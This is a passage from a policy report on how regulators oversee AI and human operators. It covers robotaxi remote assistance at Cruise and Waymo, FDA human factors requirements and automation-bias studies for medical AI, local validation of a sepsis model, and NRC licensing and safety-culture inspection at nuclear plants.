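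The UN regulation also does not cover tests like Uber's, because it governs the approval of vehicles for the market and Uber was testing a prototype with an employee on board. National and local permits govern such tests, so a country could adopt the regulation and still allow the kind of testing that led to the Tempe crash.

An audit of Cruise would have been harder. It could have examined who decides what to tell regulators after a crash, and whether the company had rehearsed this. A rehearsal might have exposed the uncoordinated processes that Quinn Emanuel found, particularly if the auditor had interrupted the video and checked whether anyone mentioned the most important fact. But employees seldom admit to an "us versus them" attitude in front of a regulator. Interviews with former staff and confidential reporting channels would be more likely to reveal it.

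The case also shows how the UN's three protections can fail together. The safety case, the management system and the monitoring reports all come from the manufacturer. A hazard that the manufacturer overlooks will be missing from the safety case, and if the manufacturer then under-reports the resulting accident, the hazard will be missing from the monitoring reports too. An authority can rely less on the manufacturer by obtaining the recorded data and comparing a sample with the manufacturer's account. For the Cruise accident, a complete copy of the video would have been enough to check the company's account.

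A clean audit may also do harm if people trust it too much. An approval authority that has spent months reviewing a company's procedures may be reluctant to believe that the company is careless, and managers may treat the certificate as proof that they are careful. Regular unannounced checks would help with both problems, although they cost more and companies dislike them.

### Remote assistants

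Driverless cars still depend on people. When a car cannot interpret a situation, it can send a request to a remote assistant, who views its camera feeds and answers a question or suggests a route. In most such systems the assistant does not steer. Assistants' training, workload and mistakes affect safety in the same way as a controller's.

Cruise had a remote assistance team on the night of its accident. Fortune reports that an exhaustive internal investigation could not establish exactly what the team's members saw. This gap is serious because nobody can determine whether an alert assistant should have stopped the car without knowing what was on the screen. A recorder in the vehicle will not necessarily capture this, so companies should also have to keep a record of the images shown to the assistant, the questions and answers, and the delay between them.

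Two more recent events involved Waymo, the largest American robotaxi company. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, its cars encountered thousands of dead traffic lights. They could treat these as four-way stops, but sometimes requested confirmation from an assistant. Waymo said the surge in requests caused delays that added to the congestion. In Austin in January 2026, a Waymo car asked an assistant whether a school bus had its warning signals on. Federal investigators reported that the assistant wrongly answered no and the car drove past the bus.

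The Austin error resembles automation bias in reverse, because the machine accepted a human's answer without checking it enough. A safer design would compare the answer with the camera images and ask a second person if the answer and images conflicted.

The power cut was a failure of capacity. Waymo told a US senator in February 2026 that it had about 70 assistants on duty at any time for some 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. Suppose that each car asks one question an hour and each answer takes 30 seconds. That keeps 25 assistants busy, and the other 45 are a comfortable reserve. If a power cut then makes 800 cars ask a question every three minutes, those cars alone need

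800 × 20 × 30 ÷ 3,600 = 133 assistants.

The usual calculation of how many assistants a company needs assumes that cars get into difficulty independently. A power cut can affect many cars at once, just as the loss of a shared power supply can disable both channels on an aircraft. An auditor should therefore ask how many assistants the company needs on its worst day, and what its cars do when nobody answers. If they stop, which is the obvious default, hundreds of them can block the streets that ambulances and fire engines need.

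## Approved medical AI and the clinics that use it

In medicine, one company makes software that reads scans, and a hospital that didn't help develop it decides who will use it and how. Robotaxi companies, by contrast, usually write the driving software and monitor their own fleets. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves the medical software but does not regulate how doctors practise. An airline needs an operating certificate before it can carry passengers in an approved aircraft, but a hospital needs no comparable certificate to start using approved AI.

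### What the FDA asks about users

A company that has developed software to mark possible tumours on chest scans will probably apply through the 510(k) route, in which a manufacturer shows that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market. The older device does not have to contain AI. According to FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), an AI device can be equivalent to a conventional one if it has the same intended use and meets other conditions, such as raising no different questions of safety and effectiveness. The FDA calls permission through the 510(k) route "clearance" and reserves "approval" for its stricter route for high-risk devices. A third route, De Novo, is for new kinds of device with lower risks.

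The human factors evidence starts with a use-related risk analysis, which lists every task a user performs, what could go wrong and how badly it could hurt someone. FDA's *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2016) puts severity ahead of probability because the probability of a user's error is very difficult to determine. The FAA takes much the same view of pilots. A task is "critical" if doing it wrongly, or not at all, could cause serious harm, and harm includes compromised medical care. For the tumour software, part of the analysis might look like this:

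| Task | Possible error | Possible harm | Safeguard to test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the whole scan | Treat a scan without marks as clear | Missed tumour | A reminder that unmarked areas still need reading |
| Choose a suitable scan | Use a type of scan the software was not trained on | Unreliable marks | The software rejects the scan |
| Check the sensitivity setting | Assume it is higher than it is | Missed tumour | The current setting stays on the screen |

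If there are critical tasks, the manufacturer tests them on the final design with people who represent the real users. The FDA recommends at least 15 participants from each distinct group, so software for radiologists and emergency doctors would need at least 30. The manufacturer's employees should not normally take part. Participants should get the same training as real users, then wait at least an hour or so before the test, because people forget some of what they learn. They work without prompting, and the manufacturer may not ask them to think aloud. If some of them make a dangerous error, the manufacturer has to show with new data that its fix works, and a promise to improve the manual is not enough.

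As in the air traffic trial, a small group can reveal common design faults but cannot show that errors are rare. Even if all 15 participants avoid a particular error, up to 18 per cent of users might still make it.

The international standard for this work is IEC 62366-1, published in 2015. The Johner Institute, a consultancy, lists it among the standards that the FDA recognises. Under the standard, the manufacturer describes the users and their surroundings, identifies hazards in the interface, and writes scenarios in which an error could do harm. It then improves the design through early user tests and evaluates the final version against the scenarios that matter most for safety. The standard lets the manufacturer choose the number of participants.

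The FDA counts foreseeable bad habits among use-related hazards, so a manufacturer cannot dismiss over-reliance as misuse. But a usability test is unlikely to reveal over-reliance, because the participants have only just started using the software.

Manufacturers have often been unsure how much of this evidence to submit. As Lenz (2026), in *FDA Issues Final Guidance for Content of Human Factors Information*, points out, it was not always clear which devices on the 510(k) route needed human factors testing. The FDA issued final guidance on the question in May 2026 and began to apply it on 1 August. FDA's *Content of Human Factors Information in Medical Device Marketing Submissions, Final Guidance* (2026), the transcript of an information session, explains its three categories:

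- **Category 1:** nothing that affects the user has changed, and the company submits a conclusion and a short summary.
- **Category 2:** the company explains in detail why it need not submit a new test, for instance because there are no critical tasks.
- **Category 3:** the company submits a full report with test results.

One of the FDA's examples for Category 1 is software that detects lesions in the gut. If the manufacturer improves the detection algorithm and leaves the interface alone, it only has to submit a summary. This saves work for both the manufacturer and the FDA, and the FDA stresses that manufacturers must still manage the risks and keep records whatever they submit. But this reasoning holds only if an algorithm affects users solely through its interface. Doctors who find that the new version misses very little may search less carefully themselves, and the new version may miss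 different lesions from the old one. A company should have to explain why neither change matters before it uses Category 1.

### The draft guidance on AI devices

The FDA's January 2025 draft guidance deals more directly with AI. It asks manufacturers to describe the intended users and their training, how the output fits into clinical work, and how much the device automates compared with current care. These users include the administrators who decide how to deploy the device. If a hospital can adjust an alert threshold, the manufacturer should explain who may change it, how a change could affect decisions, and how a clinician can see the current setting.

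The draft also covers devices without critical tasks, which don't need a human factors validation report. The FDA warns that users may be unable to verify a neural network's recommendation, particularly when they have to act urgently. It therefore suggests testing whether users can find, understand and apply information about the output when making clinical decisions. Such a test is more relevant to diagnosis than a test of buttons and menus.

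These are recommendations, and the document is still a draft. The FDA's plan for the 2026 fiscal year put it on a second-tier list. On 1 October 2026 the agency moved it to the top tier, aiming to finalise it within 12 months (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*). No final version had appeared by early December. The agency has also begun work on generative AI and released a discussion paper in August (FDA, 2026).

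### Testing the software and testing the doctor

A *standalone* test compares the software's output with the correct answer. A *reader study* compares doctors' performance with and without the software. In a typical reader study, radiologists read a few hundred scans unaided, then read them again with the AI some weeks later. According to the FDA's draft, reader studies are usually the main evidence for imaging software that helps a doctor decide, but standalone performance may matter more for software that works more autonomously.

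Testing with doctors seems to be uncommon. Wu and colleagues (2021), in *How medical AI devices are evaluated*, examined the FDA's public summaries for 130 devices and found that 126 had only retrospective studies, which use old data. Most had no side-by-side comparison of clinicians' performance with and without the AI. Sivakumar and colleagues (2025) reviewed more than 700 radiology devices and found reports of human-in-the-loop testing for about 8 per cent. That figure probably understates how often manufacturers do this testing on devices that need it, because public summaries leave things out and some of the devices only sharpen an image or reorder a queue, but it is still low for products that doctors are supposed to supervise.

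A reader study can also hide over-reliance, because it normally reports average accuracy, which can rise even when users accept more wrong recommendations. Manufacturers could use the data they already have to report separately how readers performed on the scans that the software got wrong.

### Radiologists and wrong suggestions

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating from what the radiologists believed was an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. The researchers deliberately made 12 of the other 40 wrong.

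| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11) | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced (5) | 82% | 46% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists were right less than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. The study compared right suggestions with wrong ones and did not test the radiologists without AI, so it does not show how many of the errors they would have made unaided. The group of experts was also small, nobody's health depended on the answers, and a clinic would soon stop using a tool that gave wrong advice 30 per cent of the time.

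Later experiments had better comparisons. Jabbour and colleagues (2023) gave 457 American hospital clinicians written cases of patients with breathing failure. The clinicians' diagnoses were right 73 per cent of the time without AI. Accuracy rose by about 3 percentage points with help from an ordinary model and fell by about 11 with a model that the researchers had deliberately biased. Showing the clinicians which parts of an X-ray had influenced the biased model did not significantly reduce the loss of accuracy.

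Qazi and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan, all trained in using AI. Both groups could consult a chatbot's advice on six cases. The researchers planted errors in the advice one group received on three of the cases, and that group scored 73 per cent, against 85 per cent for the other. The trial was small and used written cases, but the result suggests that a training course alone will not prevent automation bias.

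### Colonoscopy after the AI is switched off

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) examines a different risk. Four Polish centres began using AI that highlights possible polyps on live colonoscopy video. After that, the date of the examination determined whether doctors used it. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after.

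The usual measure of colonoscopy quality is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one polyp of a type that can become cancerous. In examinations done without AI, the rate fell from 28.4 per cent (226 of 795) to 22.4 per cent (145 of 648). The 95 per cent confidence interval for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

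If the AI caused the drop, only three months of using it part of the time had made doctors worse at a task they had done thousands of times. EASA asks aviation companies to assess the same risk under its deskilling objective. But the study was observational, and two of its results suggest that something else had also changed. In the second period, the detection rate in examinations *with* AI was 25.3 per cent (186 of 734), which was also below the original 28.4 per cent. The centres were also much busier, with 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period against 795 in the first. Tired doctors or healthier patients could explain part of the fall. The researchers adjusted for factors including patients' age and sex, but could not rule out every such difference.

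The study is a good reason to look for deskilling, but it is weak evidence of how large the effect is. A stronger test would introduce the AI at randomly chosen clinics and measure unaided detection at clinics with and without it over the following year.

### A screening programme redesigned around AI

The most reassuring evidence comes from MASAI, a randomised trial of nearly 106,000 women in Sweden's breast screening programme. In ordinary Swedish screening, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the AI group, software scored each examination's risk from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas on the higher-risk images. One radiologist then read the examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10.

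In 2025, Hernström and colleagues reported the cancers found at screening. In January 2026, Gommers and colleagues reported the main outcome, the number of interval cancers. These are cancers diagnosed between one screening and the next, including those that the radiologists missed.

| | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
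| Share of all these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

The trial was designed to show that the new workflow was not appreciably worse, and it did. The interval cancer rate was 12 per cent lower with AI, but the confidence interval ran from 35 per cent lower to 18 per cent higher, so the trial does not show an improvement. Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, but only 11 fewer appeared afterwards. Some of the extra cancers may have been growing so slowly that the next screening would have caught them in time, or that they would never have caused harm. Only later rounds of screening can show whether this is the case.

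MASAI tested one AI product in one region, mostly with experienced radiologists. Its results are also weak evidence about American screening, where one radiologist usually reads each mammogram. An American clinic that bought the same product could not reduce its workload by dropping second readings, and it would have to hire a second reader if it wanted two readings for the highest-risk women.

### Why the results differ

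The studies agree better than they first appear to, because they measured different things. Dratsch and colleagues measured what happens when the advice is wrong, while MASAI measured the combined effect of right and wrong advice. The difference is easy to see with the inexperienced radiologists' scores. If the AI is wrong in 30 per cent of cases, their overall accuracy is

0.7 × 80 + 0.3 × 20 = 62 per cent.

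If the AI is wrong in 5 per cent of cases, it is

0.95 × 80 + 0.05 × 20 = 77 per cent.

The radiologists are equally easy to mislead in both calculations. A trial like MASAI can therefore produce a good result despite strong automation bias, provided that the AI is seldom wrong. The clinic's safety then depends on the AI staying that accurate.

The mix of cases also matters. More than 99 in 100 women screened have no cancer, so radiologists mostly confirm that nothing is there. Radiologists have many more chances to be misled in an experiment full of suspicious images.

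The clinician's role also differed. In the study by Dratsch and colleagues, readers saw a specific answer from the AI and had to agree or disagree with it. MASAI used the AI largely to decide which examinations a second radiologist would read, so for the riskiest ones that radiologist could catch an error that the first reader and the software shared.

Reading order may be another reason, because an AI answer that appears first can shape what the doctor sees. In a German screening programme, which Eisemann and colleagues described in 2025, one software feature avoided this by waiting until the radiologist had made an independent judgement. If the radiologist judged a mammogram normal but the AI rated it highly suspicious, the software prompted a second look, and 204 women were diagnosed with cancer as a result. But the same software also labelled many examinations as normal before anyone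 read them, which could still encourage a cursory look. The study was not randomised, because radiologists chose when to use the AI.

The Polish study measured how doctors perform once the AI is absent, which MASAI was not designed to do. If deskilling does occur, it might even have made the AI group in MASAI look better by comparison. Radiologists who read for both groups and had grown used to the AI would have read less well without it, making ordinary screening look worse than it was.

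### What Michigan found in its sepsis alarm

A hospital can't tell from a product's approval how the AI will perform on its patients or whether its staff can cope with the alerts. Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's hospital system, had problems like these with a model that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The model was made by Epic, whose electronic records software many American hospitals use. The model had no FDA approval, so the hospitals were the main independent check on it.

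**Local validation.** In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, Wong and colleagues (2021) tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan Medicine. They measured how often it ranked a patient who developed sepsis above one who did not, where chance is 50 per cent. They found 63 per cent, while Epic had reported 76 to 83. Epic objected that the researchers had not tuned the model first, which is an argument for tuning and validating it locally before use.

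The FDA's draft guidance shows that approved devices need local checks too. A manufacturer and a hospital may both have a data field called "sex", but one may record sex at birth and the other what patients report. Software may also reject images as poor quality before analysing them, and the FDA warns that these may be the difficult cases. A hospital's tool could then be accurate on the images it accepts but give no result for the patients who most need one.

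**Thresholds.** At a threshold within Epic's recommended range, the model would have flagged 18 per cent of stays but missed 67 per cent of the patients with sepsis. A lower threshold would catch more sepsis cases but set off more false alarms. The right balance depends on the ward. In the Michigan data, where 7 per cent of patients had sepsis, about one alert in eight was correct. On a ward where only 2 per cent have sepsis, about one in 26 would be correct at the same threshold and error rates.

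The 6,971 alerts in ten and a half months come to about 22 a day. If a nurse or doctor needed 15 minutes to assess each one, the hospital would need more than five hours of their time every day. It would also have to teach staff that a patient without an alert may still have sepsis, because two-thirds of the patients with sepsis had no alert.

**Monitoring.** When Covid-19 arrived in 2020, many patients had fevers and fast breathing without the kind of sepsis the model was built to find. Across 24 hospitals that used it, daily alerts rose by 43 per cent while patient numbers fell by 35 per cent, so alerts per patient more than doubled.

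In April 2020 Michigan's clinical AI committee switched the alerts off, according to Finlayson and colleagues in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (2021). The committee had the authority to do this and knew whom to instruct. A hospital without such a committee might have left the alerts on while its nurses learned to ignore them.

These duties recur with each software update. Under the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), a manufacturer can have certain future changes to its AI authorised in advance and then make them without a new application. This lets improvements reach patients sooner, but a hospital may be using a newer version than the one it validated.

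### Should hospitals have these duties?

There is a good case for leaving this work to hospitals. They know their patients, scanners and rosters, can find out later which patients actually had sepsis, and can switch a tool off the same day. A manufacturer selling to 500 hospitals can do none of this as well, and an FDA reviewer cannot judge whether a night shift has time for 22 alerts. The FDA acknowledges that testing before sale may not fully control the risks, because performance can change with patients and equipment, and that manufacturers cannot completely control the places where their devices are used.

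However, a single hospital often has too little data. Suppose a clinic screens 10,000 women a year, about 80 of whom have or soon develop breast cancer, and its true detection rate is 80 per cent. By chance alone, the rate it measures in a given year could range from about 71 to 89 per cent, so a real fall of 5 points could not be distinguished from chance. The clinic would also have to wait up to two years to count the interval cancers. It can watch simpler signs, such as the number of alerts or how often doctors overrule the AI, and these would have been enough in the case of the sepsis model. Detecting slower changes requires data pooled from many hospitals, which the manufacturer is best placed to collect. Yet according to the FDA's draft, the agency generally does not require a plan for monitoring performance in a 510(k) application.

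*Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals* (Nong et al., 2025) analysed survey answers from 2,425 hospitals for 2023. About 65 per cent used predictive models, mostly from the company that supplied their electronic records. Of those, 61 per cent had checked a model for accuracy on their own data and 44 per cent had checked one for bias. Richer hospitals and those in larger systems were more likely to run these checks. In a federal survey for 2024, about four in five hospitals using such models reported evaluating the models' accuracy, which suggests improvement.

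The hospitals reported these answers themselves, and a "yes" could mean anything from a study like Michigan's to a brief check in a spreadsheet. The surveys also cover predictive models in general, many of which never needed FDA approval, so they give only indirect evidence about approved devices.

American law does little to close the gap. The Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals, issued voluntary guidance in September 2025 that includes local validation and monitoring. EU law does place duties on organisations that deploy high-risk AI, as a later section explains. Scott Gottlieb, a former head of the FDA, wants Congress to create a separate framework for models that academic medical centres build and use themselves. He argues they should be neither regulated as commercial devices nor left unregulated, according to *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical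 AI models* from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists. His proposal concerns the hospitals with the most expertise, whereas a small rural hospital that buys its AI may not employ anyone who could repeat Michigan's test.

The FDA could help such hospitals without regulating them by requiring manufacturers to supply a tested procedure for local validation. The procedure would specify the number of cases needed and the result at which a hospital should not switch the tool on. The draft guidance lists instructions for site-specific testing among the details a manufacturer might publish about its model, but does not require them.

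## Nuclear licensing of control rooms and organisations

A company that wants to run a nuclear plant with a new control room has to provide evidence about its crews before start-up, whereas an American hospital can start using approved AI without showing a regulator that its staff can work with it safely. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) approves the plant's design, licenses the company and each control room operator, and keeps inspectors at the site for as long as the plant runs.

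### Three Mile Island and Chernobyl

On 28 March 1979 a relief valve at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania stuck open and let cooling water escape from the reactor. The operators thought the valve had closed because a light in the control room went out, but the light showed only that the valve had been sent a signal to close. More than a hundred alarms sounded. The operators believed that the reactor contained too much water, so they cut back the emergency cooling, and about half the core melted.

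*Exploring the relationship between safety culture and safety performance* (Morrow, Koves and Barnes, 2014) quotes the NRC's investigation of Three Mile Island, which concluded that the main deficiencies in reactor safety were "not hardware problems, they are management problems". The agency then began to review control rooms formally. Its rules now require a control room design that reflects "state-of-the-art human factors principles" and a console that displays the plant's main safety readings. The NRC's *Development of Scalable Human Factors Engineering Review Plans* (2026) still lists direct indication of equipment status, which the light at Three Mile Island failed to give, among the requirements for new plants.

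The Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986 during a test for which the staff had disabled safety systems. Advisers to the International Atomic Energy Agency concluded that good procedures were not enough without a "nuclear safety culture", a term they introduced to the industry. In 1992 the same group put more of the blame on the reactor's design. The accident was still partly organisational, because some of the designers had known about a dangerous flaw and the operators had not been properly warned.

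Aviation took up the idea later. According to *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Future Aviation Safety Culture* (2024), European aviation relied on training, design and safety management systems until a runway collision in Milan in 2001 and a mid-air collision over Überlingen in 2002 showed that these were not enough.

### From task analysis to the simulator

The NRC's *Human Factors Engineering Program Review Model* (NUREG-0711) describes how the agency's staff should judge an applicant's human factors work. The current version, from 2012, has twelve elements. The first covers whether the human factors team has enough authority inside the company to influence the design. The document is guidance, so an applicant may propose another way to meet the regulations.

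Suppose a backup cooling pump has to be started within 20 minutes of a certain kind of leak. The designers first look for problems that crews at earlier plants had with similar equipment. They then decide whether to give the job to a person, to automation or to both. If they give it to a person, they use a task analysis to list the alarms, readings and controls needed, and a staffing analysis to check that somebody on the smallest permitted shift is free to do it.

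The designers also consult the plant's risk assessment. If failing to start the pump would greatly increase the risk, starting it counts as an "important human action", and the design has to make mistakes less likely and easier to correct. Boeing's engineers relied on an equally important action by pilots, but nobody had identified it as needing the same treatment.

Once the screens, procedures and training are ready, the applicant carries out *integrated system validation*, in which real crews work through normal operation, equipment faults and accidents on a full simulator. The testers may work for the applicant but must never have belonged to the design team. The simulator has to reproduce the alarms, the delays in the readings, the noise of the room and even the displays that the scenario does not require. Boeing's simulator sessions, which left out the other warnings that a broken sensor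 triggers, would not have met this standard.

The crews should be typical of the people who will run the plant. The applicant may not use its designers, people who took part in earlier evaluations or crews picked for their skill. Participants train until their performance is stable, but they do not practise the test scenarios. The trials also cover shift handovers and the minimum number of staff.

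### What counts as a pass

An applicant that submits its test plan for review must include the scenarios, measures and pass criteria. The NRC does not accept a promise to work out the method later. A pass criterion can have one of four bases.

| Basis | Source of the limit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement | Engineering analysis | The pump runs within 20 minutes, before the core can overheat |
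| Benchmark | One existing system that is already acceptable | Crews find a leak as quickly as they do in the old control room |
| Norm | Many earlier systems | Workload stays within the range recorded at earlier plants |
| Expert judgement | Specialists in the subject | Experienced instructors rate the crew's communication as adequate |

A requirement is the most convincing basis for a limit because it comes from the physics of the reactor. Teamwork has no such physical limit, so somebody has to judge it. The applicant also labels each measure as either pass/fail or diagnostic. Diagnostic measures only help to explain the result. An applicant could be tempted to label a measure it might fail as diagnostic, so the NRC has good reason to see the labels before the results.

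If a crew fails a pass/fail measure, the applicant must resolve the problem before accepting the design. It normally checks the solution with the method that revealed the problem. It must also consider whether several small faults add up to a serious one.

NUREG-0711's criteria for choosing participants do not set a number of crews. When there are only a few crews, measuring their times gives more information than counting failures. Suppose that six crews start the pump after 10, 11, 12, 13, 14 and 15 minutes with one design, and six crews take 12, 14, 15, 16, 18 and 19 minutes with a rival design. If the limit is 20 minutes, no crew fails with either design. But if the times follow a bell curve, and we allow for the small samples, about 9 per cent of crews would exceed the limit with the second design and under 1 per cent with the first. The NRC asks applicants to leave a margin because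 real performance may vary more than in the tests.

The method has other limits. Crews in a simulator expect something to go wrong and know they are being watched. The NRC acknowledges that a test may lack the conflicts between production and safety that arise in a working plant. For example, a supervisor who shuts down a simulated reactor doesn't have to explain the lost revenue.

### After start-up

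The company starts monitoring its crews when the plant first loads fuel. It does not have to repeat the whole validation, but it must watch for trends, find the causes of serious failures and prevent those failures from recurring. It can do much of this during routine training, because American plants must have access to a simulator that matches their own control room.

If crews took 12 minutes on average to start the pump during validation and take 16 minutes three years later, the company has evidence of a problem before any real leak. The cause might be deskilling, a confusing new display or a change in training. An airport that introduced an AI assistant could similarly time its controllers in regular sessions with the assistant switched off.

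### Reaching the company behind the crew

In March 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten a hole through the thick steel of the reactor vessel's lid. Only a stainless steel lining less than a centimetre thick still held in the pressure. Rust and acid deposits had been visible for years, and the owner had given the NRC misleading accounts of its inspections. The NRC had also agreed to let the plant run some weeks past the date it had wanted for an inspection. Its inspector general later found that concern about the cost to the owner had strongly influenced that decision.

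The Union of Concerned Scientists (2017), a group critical of the industry, names Davis-Besse among the plants that had severe safety problems because managers ignored workers or retaliated against them. In 2006 the NRC changed its inspections to give more weight to safety culture.

Morrow and colleagues describe how NRC inspections worked around 2011. If an inspector found a mechanic repairing a valve without an approved work order, for example, the inspector would record the violation and might also attribute it to a wider weakness, such as poor control of work. Four or more findings with the same attribution within 12 months formed a theme. If the NRC was not satisfied with the company's response to the theme, it raised a formal issue. Inspectors also considered whether staff felt free to report problems.

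The NRC set out its general expectations for safety culture in a June 2011 policy statement. Lochbaum (2014), in *NRC and Safety Culture*, objected that the agency called a positive safety culture important without requiring one. The omission is less serious than it sounds, because a rule requiring managers to have the right values would be nearly impossible to enforce. American rules do forbid retaliation against workers who raise safety concerns, and require plants to correct the problems they find.

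In Britain, condition 36 of a nuclear plant's operating licence, on organisational capability, requires the company to maintain enough money and people to run the site safely. The company must also grade planned changes to its structure or staffing by their importance for safety, and the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) can stop a change. A company that wanted to dismiss half its maintenance planners because AI now drafted their schedules would have to assess what else those planners did, such as noticing that two jobs would disable both backup pumps at once. EASA's proposed provisions for organisations contain no equivalent.

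### Does a better culture score mean a safer plant?

Morrow and colleagues tested whether nuclear sites with stronger safety cultures also operated more safely. In the summer of 2010, 2,876 workers at 63 sites, 97 per cent of the American total, completed an online survey. About half of those invited responded, an average of 46 per site. The final analysis used 60 statements, such as "nuclear safety takes priority over production goals", which respondents rated from 1 to 7. The researchers compared each site's average rating with its performance that year and the next.

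A correlation of 0 means no straight-line relationship, and −1 means that problems fall in perfect step as the culture score rises.

| Measure of performance | Correlation in 2010 | Correlation in 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Unplanned emergency shutdowns | −0.37 | −0.27 |
| Impurities and corrosion products in plant systems | −0.27 | −0.45 |
| Events caused by human error | −0.36 | −0.22* |
| Production lost to unplanned events | −0.11* | −0.31 |
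| Safety complaints to the NRC | −0.21* | −0.36 |
| Injuries to staff | 0.01* | −0.25* |

*Not statistically significant.

The full set had 11 measures in each of two years, giving 22 correlations with the overall score. Of these, 13 were statistically significant, while chance alone would produce about one. The relationship is probably real but modest. With a correlation of −0.37, about 62 of every 100 plants in the lower half for culture would also be in the worse half for shutdowns, compared with 50 if the two were unrelated. An inspector could use a low score to decide where to look first, but could hardly refuse a licence because of it.

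Some of the more detailed results are unstable. Staff ratings of training had a correlation of −0.46 with shutdowns in 2010 but only −0.09 in 2011. The researchers also found that the nine parts of the survey together explained 48 per cent of the differences in the next year's complaints. With only 63 sites, nine sets of random numbers would on average explain

9 ÷ 62 = 15 per cent.

Adjusting for this reduces the 48 per cent to 39, which is still substantial. However, the survey explained only 10 per cent of the variation in the next year's inspection findings attributed to culture, less than random numbers would.

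Even a stable correlation would not show what caused what. Workers may rate their managers lower after two emergency shutdowns. A plant short of money might have both worn equipment and resentful staff. The 2011 figures help a little, since later shutdowns cannot have influenced earlier answers, but a plant with worn equipment in 2010 probably still had it in 2011. The analysis did not test whether the survey improved on a forecast from the plant's past performance. Morrow and colleagues acknowledge that a single survey cannot establish cause.

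Some of the measures also overlap with the survey, since workers who distrust their managers may both give low ratings and complain to the NRC. Shutdowns and water chemistry are better tests because they do not depend on anyone's opinion of the company. Employees of the NRC and the industry's own safety institute, which both promote safety culture, wrote the study, but they reported the weak results as well as the strong ones.

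Reviews of research in other industries, summarised by Morrow and colleagues, found similar correlations of roughly −0.2 to −0.4 between safety culture and accidents or injuries. Correlations with safe behaviour were stronger, at 0.43 to 0.61, but workers reported their own behaviour, and those who wanted to make a good impression could have done so on both questionnaires. One study that followed workers for five years found that a group's shared attitude to safety predicted behaviour, and behaviour predicted accidents the next year, but the attitude did not predict those accidents directly.

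An authority that uses surveys also has to choose whom to ask. *I Asked 30,000 People in the Nuclear Industry About Safety Culture* reports that managers almost always rate the culture higher than the people who do the work. Interviewing one director, as in the trial of the air traffic assistant, was therefore a particularly weak way to assess a company.

### Paperwork and conduct

Nothing in the 2010 survey suggests that a plant's licence depended on the answers. If it did, managers would have a reason to teach staff the right answers through posters and training, and scores would soon be excellent. Almost everyone already endorsed some of the survey's statements. Those about the respondent's own responsibility for safety averaged 6.54 out of 7, and were of little use for telling good plants from bad ones.

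Regulators can reply that they inspect conduct, not attitudes. An inspector can check the last 20 problem reports for how long each stayed open, who closed it and whether anyone repaired the equipment, without having to ask whether managers welcome bad news. Similarly, an inspector at Boeing could have asked employees how to report a safety concern and learned that many did not know.

This is a good reply, but companies can misrepresent their conduct too. Managers can close reports promptly without fixing anything, and records at Davis-Besse made the cleaning of the reactor lid look better than it was, so inspectors have to examine the lid itself. Even that is no guarantee, since the NRC had inspectors based at Davis-Besse while acid was corroding the steel.

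Inspecting conduct also takes time, and the NRC is reducing the time it spends. In February 2026 its staff proposed changes that could cut annual direct inspection hours at American plants by 38 per cent, according to Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026). The Commission then approved major revisions. Morgan Lewis' *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* (2026) explains that the Commission dropped five inspection procedures, which had found few problems, and moved their most important parts into other procedures. The commissioners also instructed staff to carry out the team inspection of how plants find and correct problems every three years, with two fewer inspectors and a narrower scope.

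One argument for the cuts is that inspectors who spend less time on unproductive checks can concentrate on greater risks. But *NRC adopts ROP updates*, in Nuclear News, reports that the changes will also produce fewer findings of very low safety significance. A mechanic's missing work order is usually such a finding, and inspectors detect cultural problems by noticing that several of these findings have the same cause. With fewer findings, they will take longer to see a pattern.

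### AI reaches the plants

In September 2024 the Canadian, British and American regulators published *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications*, a 27-page joint paper for developers, plant owners and regulators. Nuclear Engineering International's *UK regulators issue nuclear AI guidelines* lists its main topics, including human and organisational factors and how to manage a system according to its autonomy and the consequences of its failure. As NucNet reported, the regulators want "the right balance of trust" between operators and AI. They do not make this a test that an applicant could pass or fail. CNSC, ONR and NRC (2024) state that the paper is neither a requirement nor guidance. (CNSC is the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission.)

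NUREG-0711 could provide part of the missing test. A plant that wanted to use AI to diagnose faults could run its crews through simulated accidents, including some in which the AI was wrong, and apply the existing limits on time and accuracy. Crews would still have 20 minutes to start the pump, whether a person or the AI made the diagnosis.

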